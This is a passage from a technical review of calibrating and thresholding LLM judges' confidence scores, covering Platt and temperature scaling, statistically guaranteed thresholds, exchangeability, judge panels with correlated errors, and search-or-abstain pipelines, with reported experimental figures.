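| Temperature | All seven other tasks | 0.251 | 17% |
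| Platt | 16 local cases | 0.278 | 12% |
| Temperature | 16 local cases | 0.243 | 9% |

Platt scaling with borrowed labels did harm in 34% of transfers, and temperature scaling with local labels did harm in 9%, but the two differ in both formula and labels. Local labels clearly helped Platt scaling. Temperature scaling did almost as well with borrowed labels, doing harm in 13% of transfers, and the difference from 9% could be due to chance.

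Platt scaling probably transfers badly because the intercept, b, reflects the accuracy on the original task. If 90% of answers were right on that task and only 40% are right on the new one, b pushes the scores in the wrong direction. Each fit also had only 24 labelled cases. In about a fifth of the fits, the slope, a, fell almost to zero, which gives nearly every answer the same score.

None of these corrections produced good confidence scores. Reporting 0.5 for every answer, which conveys no information, gives a Brier score of 0.25. The original scores were much worse than that, and the best correction was barely better than it. For judges this weak, most of the benefit came from pulling the scores towards 0.5.

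A borrowed correction can do more harm to a stronger judge. For four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters, borrowed Platt scaling made the Brier score worse in 55% of transfers. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it worsened the average score from 0.232 to 0.284, while Platt scaling on 16 local labels improved it to 0.180. That local result covers only eight tasks and one judge, but it is consistent with the others.

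An operator can't reliably predict whether a correction will transfer to another task by comparing accuracy on the two, as Afrin and Shihab show with a simple example. Suppose scores of 0.25 and 0.75 occur equally often. On one task, answers with those scores are right 25% and 75% of the time, so calibration is perfect. On another, the rates are reversed, so every score is off by 0.5, although accuracy is 50% on both tasks. In the main experiment, the correlation between the difference in accuracy and the change in the Brier score after Platt scaling was only 0.25, and it fell to 0.09 when a different model wrote the answers.

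They also built a statistical test to detect corrections that fail on the new task, but even with 1,024 labels it found only 13% of the bad ones. Fitting a local temperature with 16 labels helped more. An audit sample can supply these labels, though 16 are too few to show that the result is well calibrated.

A better Brier score does not guarantee better decisions either. In one test, the pipeline accepted answers that scored at least 0.5 and incurred a penalty of 0.5 for each answer it declined. Platt scaling fitted on the other seven tasks raised the average penalty from 0.507 to 0.728, because it pushed many scores below the threshold and cut the share of accepted answers from 74% to 37%. The size of this increase is doubtful, because a threshold of 0.5 implies a penalty of 1 for a wrong acceptance, and the average then could not exceed 0.685 with 37% accepted. But the cause is clear enough,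 and an operator who rescales the scores should check the acceptance rate before using them.

### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

Even with labels from the right task, chance can make a threshold look better than it is. In one test, Jung and colleagues wanted GPT-4-turbo to agree with people on at least 90% of the summary comparisons it judged. Across 1,000 random splits of the data, a threshold chosen to give 90% agreement on the labelled half met the target on the other half in only 47.5% of runs. This is expected, because an estimate with no safety margin is too optimistic about half the time.

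Their method adds a margin:

1. The operator chooses the highest acceptable error rate α among accepted verdicts and an acceptable probability δ that the method fails. People label a random sample of cases.
2. Starting with a very high threshold, the operator counts the accepted verdicts in the sample and the errors among them.
3. The operator calculates an upper bound, which is the highest true error rate that would produce so few errors with a probability of at least δ.
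4. If the bound is no higher than α, the operator lowers the threshold slightly and repeats the calculation.
5. At the first threshold that fails, the operator stops and uses the previous one.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the true error rate above the chosen threshold is then at most α. Suppose both α and δ are 0.10. If the threshold accepts 100 labelled verdicts, it passes with 5 errors, where the upper bound on the error rate is 9.1%, but fails with 6. With 400 accepted verdicts, it passes with up to 31 errors, or 7.75%, because a larger sample needs a smaller margin. The first threshold must accept at least 22 labelled verdicts, since with fewer the bound is above 10% even if there are no errors.

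The fixed order prevents the operator from picking a lucky threshold out of hundreds. The operator can end up with a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the sequence passes the test, and the chance of that is at most δ.

In the summary test, the method met its agreement target in 90.8% of runs but gave a verdict on only 55.7% of cases. The two cheaper of its three judges gave more than half of those verdicts. Raising the target to 95% cut the share of cases with a verdict to 28.9%.

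The method in *SCOPE* accepts more cases in return for a weaker promise. It requires

(number of errors) − α × (number accepted) ≤ −1

on the labelled cases. With α at 0.10 and 100 accepted verdicts, this allows 9 errors instead of 5. In the experiments, the average error rate was between 9.7% and 9.9%, just under the limit. But the promise concerns the average over many possible labelled samples. An operator has only one sample, and the threshold it gives may well have an error rate above 10%. For a single high-stakes pipeline, the stricter method seems worth its lower acceptance rate.

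### What exchangeability demands

These guarantees assume that the labelled cases and future ones are exchangeable, meaning that any ordering of them is equally likely. A random sample of last month's cases meets this condition if next month's cases come from the same mix and the judge and its prompt stay the same. A sample of escalated cases does not, because they are harder than the accepted ones. A public benchmark usually doesn't either.

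*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) tested what happens when the condition fails. It studied filters that remove doubtful claims from a model's answers, using a threshold meant to guarantee the accuracy of the rest. The guarantee failed when the labelled claims came from a different source. Some scoring methods still kept the accuracy up, but they made the answers much less useful. Training a model on a judge's scores can also break the condition because, as *Range-GRPO* (2026) points out, each update changes the answers being judged.

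Even when the condition holds, the guarantee applies only to the average error rate, so the rate for a rare kind of claim can be much higher. *CS-WCP* (2026), which proposes a guarantee for when the mix of cases changes, warns that meeting a statistical target does not show that a judge is unbiased or suitable for decisions without human review.

Some methods try to correct for a change in the cases by giving more weight to labelled cases that resemble the new ones. Afrin and Shihab found that this did no better than the ordinary correction. A simple classifier could almost perfectly tell one task's questions from another's, so no labelled cases resembled the new ones closely enough. *Reliable LLM-as-a-judge Evaluation via Transferable Calibration*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, attributes such failures to irrelevant detail in full texts. Its method first reduces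 each case to a short description of features that explain the judge's errors, then weights cases by those features. Its guarantees held up better than those of other methods when the judge model, the source of the answers or the topic changed. But the proof applies to the descriptions, so the guarantee could still fail if they leave out a feature that affects errors.

### Guarantees for several stages

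When cheap models pass difficult cases to stronger ones, an operator may want to limit the errors from the whole chain. Sun and colleagues do this for models that answer questions, but the same calculation would work for judges. They set a limit on the chain's total accepted-error risk, which is the sum of the risks at each stage, and divide that limit among the stages.

They choose the thresholds on one set of labelled cases, compare the candidates on a second, and then test the winner on fresh cases for each stage. A stage with m accepted errors in n cases passes if

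(m + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ its share of the limit.

Adding 1 to both the error count and the case count leaves a small margin by treating the next case as an error. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the published statistic for the first model implies 81 accepted errors in 318 cases. Adding 1 to each gives 82/319, or 25.7%, just under the model's 26.3% share. The chain goes into use only if every stage passes.

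Checking each stage separately shows which one is at fault, but it can also reject a chain whose total risk is acceptable. On a mathematics test with a total risk limit of 25%, the stages' combined risk was 18.2%, yet the chain failed because the third model's risk was 3.12%, above its 3.07% share of the limit.

The main results use a limit of 45%, which would let almost half of all cases end as accepted errors, though measured risk at that limit was between 16.7% and 35.0%. The smallest limits that passed were 35%, 30% and 40% on the three tests. The experiment demonstrates the accounting but gives no reason to use this chain, because the middle model alone was both cheaper and more accurate than the whole chain on all three tests. On the mathematics test, the middle model was right 86.7% of the time, compared with 75.3% for the chain.

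The MMLU figures also raise doubts about exchangeability. The fresh cases imply a total accepted-error risk of about 40%, while the 300 final test cases gave 16.7%. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap this large. This one was in the safe direction, but a gap of the same size in the other direction would make the guarantee worthless.

The limit also does not cover cases that every model declines. The pipeline still returns the most confident of the models' answers, but a mistake there does not count as an accepted error. The pipeline used this fallback in only 3 of 300 cases on the mathematics test and never on the others. An operator with a similar fallback should count its errors, because users receive these answers too.

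### Improving the ranking

To accept more verdicts at the same error rate, an operator needs a confidence measure that better separates right verdicts from wrong ones. Jung and colleagues put a few examples of one person's past choices in the judge's prompt, repeat this for five people, and average the resulting probabilities. On one dataset, this raised GPT-4-turbo's AUROC from 0.642 to 0.723 and lowered its ECE from 0.217 to 0.095.

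The method is meant to imitate how different people would judge the case. But when Jung and colleagues gave the examples random labels, the AUROC still rose to 0.705 and the ECE still fell to 0.113. So most of the improvement came from varying the prompt and averaging the results, which an operator can do without records of individual people's choices.

SCOPE measures confidence by showing the judge each pair of answers in both orders and averaging the two probabilities. If the judge gives answer A a probability of 0.95 when A comes first but 0.25 when it comes second, the average is 0.60, which correctly marks the verdict as doubtful. The measure takes only two calls per pair and had the highest AUROC in most of SCOPE's tests.

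*Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (Jin, Tao and colleagues, 2026, also at ICML) trains a small neural network to produce the confidence score. Its inputs are the judge's probabilities under many different sets of examples. Training penalises the network when it fails to score a verdict that people disagreed with clearly below one they agreed with. With Llama3-70B as the judge, the AUROC on four datasets ranged from 0.68 to 0.79, compared with 0.61 to 0.74 using Jung's method.

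The network needs about 3,000 training examples for each dataset. It may also need many judge calls, because five people with five examples each give 155 possible sets. That may be affordable with a small open model, but it would be hard to afford with a leading commercial one.

When Jin and colleagues used the new confidence measure to set thresholds that should guarantee a level of agreement, the results often fell short. At least 90% of runs should have reached the target of 85% agreement. With the stronger of two chains of judges, 94.8% and 92.7% of runs reached it on two datasets, but only 79.2% and 51.6% did on the other two. With the weaker chain, the figures ranged from 42.8% to 82.1%. Jung's confidence measure did worse in every case.

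Jin and colleagues attribute such failures to confidence measures for which higher confidence does not always mean fewer errors. This weakness can make the search stop too early and accept too few cases, but it should not break the guarantee, because the argument about the first bad threshold holds however the error rate rises and falls. The failures may have another cause. In a chain, for instance, the second judge's threshold is valid only if it was set using cases that the first judge passed on, which are harder than average. Whatever the cause, an operator should check a guaranteed threshold on labelled cases that were not used to set it.

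### Panels and second judges

An operator can combine several judges instead of adjusting one judge's confidence. Tian and colleagues gave one model the verdicts, confidence scores and explanations of several others and had it make the final decision. They tried 12 models in this role on the 350 JudgeBench pairs. The table shows three of them, along with a simple majority vote.

| Final decision | Accuracy alone | Accuracy combining | ECE alone | ECE combining |
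|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 77.4% | 86.3% | 11.8 | 6.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.9% | 68.6% | 12.1 | 21.4 |
| GPT-4o | 49.7% | 49.7% | 39.3 | 44.1 |
| Majority vote | – | 80.0% | – | 10.8 |

When combining judges' verdicts, Qwen3 overruled the majority 46 times and was right 34 times, while GPT-4o overruled it 118 times and was right only 6 times. DeepSeek-R1 was almost as accurate as Qwen3 when judging alone but much worse at combining verdicts, so an operator can't choose the combining model by its accuracy as a judge. A majority vote is a safer default until labelled cases show that a particular model improves on it.

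A panel may not be necessary. In the same paper, DeepSeek-R1 judged each pair ten times, and its majority verdicts were 85.4% accurate, with an ECE of 7.2. The best combining model got only three more verdicts right out of 350. However, repetition made calibration worse for most other judges, so this result may be limited to DeepSeek-R1 and similar models.

The value of a panel depends on how often its members make the same mistakes. If n equally accurate judges have an average error correlation of r, averaging their verdicts reduces random error only as much as

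n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent judges would. With the correlations that *SynthAVE* measured, 0.34 between model families and 0.53 within one, nine judges from different families are worth about 2.4 independent ones, and nine from one family about 1.7. With a correlation of 0.34, even an unlimited number would be worth fewer than three.

Shared errors also make the common rule of accepting a verdict when two judges agree less reliable. Suppose each judge is wrong on 15% of cases that have two possible answers. If their errors were independent, only 3.0% of the verdicts they agreed on would be wrong. If their errors had a correlation of 0.34, 7.9% would be wrong. The second judge would still roughly halve the error rate, but an operator who assumed independence would expect less than half the accepted errors that actually occurred.

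Adding more judges doesn't make agreement fully reliable. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine judges were wrong on the same 51 items. If they gave the same wrong answer on each of these, a pipeline that accepted only unanimous verdicts would have been wrong on 15% of the verdicts it accepted. An operator should therefore audit unanimous verdicts to measure their error rate, as for any other accepted verdict, before treating agreement as high confidence.

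Giving a second judge different information may help more than using a different model, just as checks at hand-offs work best when the checker can see the source.

### Looking up evidence or abstaining

A judge can be uncertain because it lacks a fact. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, by the same researchers as SCOPE, adds a web search to the pipeline. The judge first decides from memory whether an answer to a factual question is right. If its confidence is too low, the software searches the web and the judge decides again using the top three results. If the judge is still unsure, the case goes to a person.

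In one example, a judge wrongly accepted Steve Carell as the voice of a character in the cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*, then rejected that answer when given search results that listed Johnny Depp. Across all the tests, search results raised the judges' accuracy, in one case from 44% to 88%.

The experiments used 2,000 questions from each of four datasets, and half of these served to set the two thresholds. With an allowed error rate of 20% among accepted verdicts, a Qwen3-8B judge could accept 5% of cases from memory on HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, and 74% with the search step.

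Much of this increase may come from the new prompt rather than the evidence, though. In a control test, the judge got the second prompt without search results, and the pipeline could still accept 57% of the HotpotQA cases. The paper's text gives a maximum of 7% for versions without a search, which contradicts its own table. The 7% belongs to a different control, in which the judge only reconsidered its first verdict. By the table's figures, the new prompt accounts for about three quarters of the increase. An operator who adds a search step should run the same control, because rewording a prompt is much cheaper than searching the web.

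An allowed error rate of 20% is also too high for many uses. At 5%, the full method accepted between 0% and 21% of cases, depending on the judge and the dataset. The formal guarantee is weaker than it looks because the researchers searched many pairs of thresholds and kept the pair that accepted the most cases. Correcting for this search cut the share of accepted HotpotQA cases from 74% to 30%. On TriviaQA, an easier dataset, the share fell from 63% to 1% at an allowed error rate of 10%. The method could probably accept more cases than this and still have a valid guarantee, since the correction is very cautious and measured error rates stayed within the limits even without it.

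Search results change over time, which could break exchangeability. When the researchers repeated the searches about three months later, many of the pages had changed, but the old thresholds still kept the error rate within the limit. Search results can also mislead the judge, and they made it less confident in 14% to 29% of cases, especially when they only partly answered the question or contradicted each other.

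The largest weakness is that the pipeline searches only when the judge is uncertain. If the judge had been confident enough about Steve Carell, the pipeline would have accepted the error without looking anything up. The first threshold, below which the pipeline searches, therefore needs to be supported by labelled cases. Facts that are easy to check, such as whether a customer placed an order, may be simplest to look up every time.

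Abstaining without a search has the same weakness, and it saves labour only if the judge can accept a good share of cases at the error rate the operator needs.

### Matching the repair to the fault

The label counts below are rough guides from the experiments above. An operator needs further labelled cases to check that the repair worked.

| Repair | Fault it fixes | Labels it needs | How it fails |
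|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Confidence too far from 0.5, or too close to it | A few dozen local cases; 16 helped in one test | Cannot separate errors that share a score with right verdicts |
| Platt scaling | The same, plus scores that are all too high or too low | A few dozen local cases or more | Often does harm when fitted on another task |
| Threshold set directly on labelled cases | A badly placed threshold for one decision with fixed costs | A few hundred | Misses its target about half the time without a margin |
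| Threshold with a guarantee | A threshold that looks good by luck | 500 to 1,000 or more | Loses the guarantee when cases or the judge change; may accept very little |
| Learned confidence | Poor ranking of right and wrong verdicts | About 3,000 per dataset | Needs retraining for each judge and task, and many judge calls |
| Panel or combining model | Mistakes that differ between judges | A few hundred to choose and test the combination | Members share errors; a poor combining model overrules right verdicts |
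| Looking up evidence | Missing facts | About 1,000 to set both thresholds | Skips confident errors; search results may mislead |
| Abstaining | Errors among low-confidence verdicts | The same as for the threshold | Leaves confident errors in place and adds review work |
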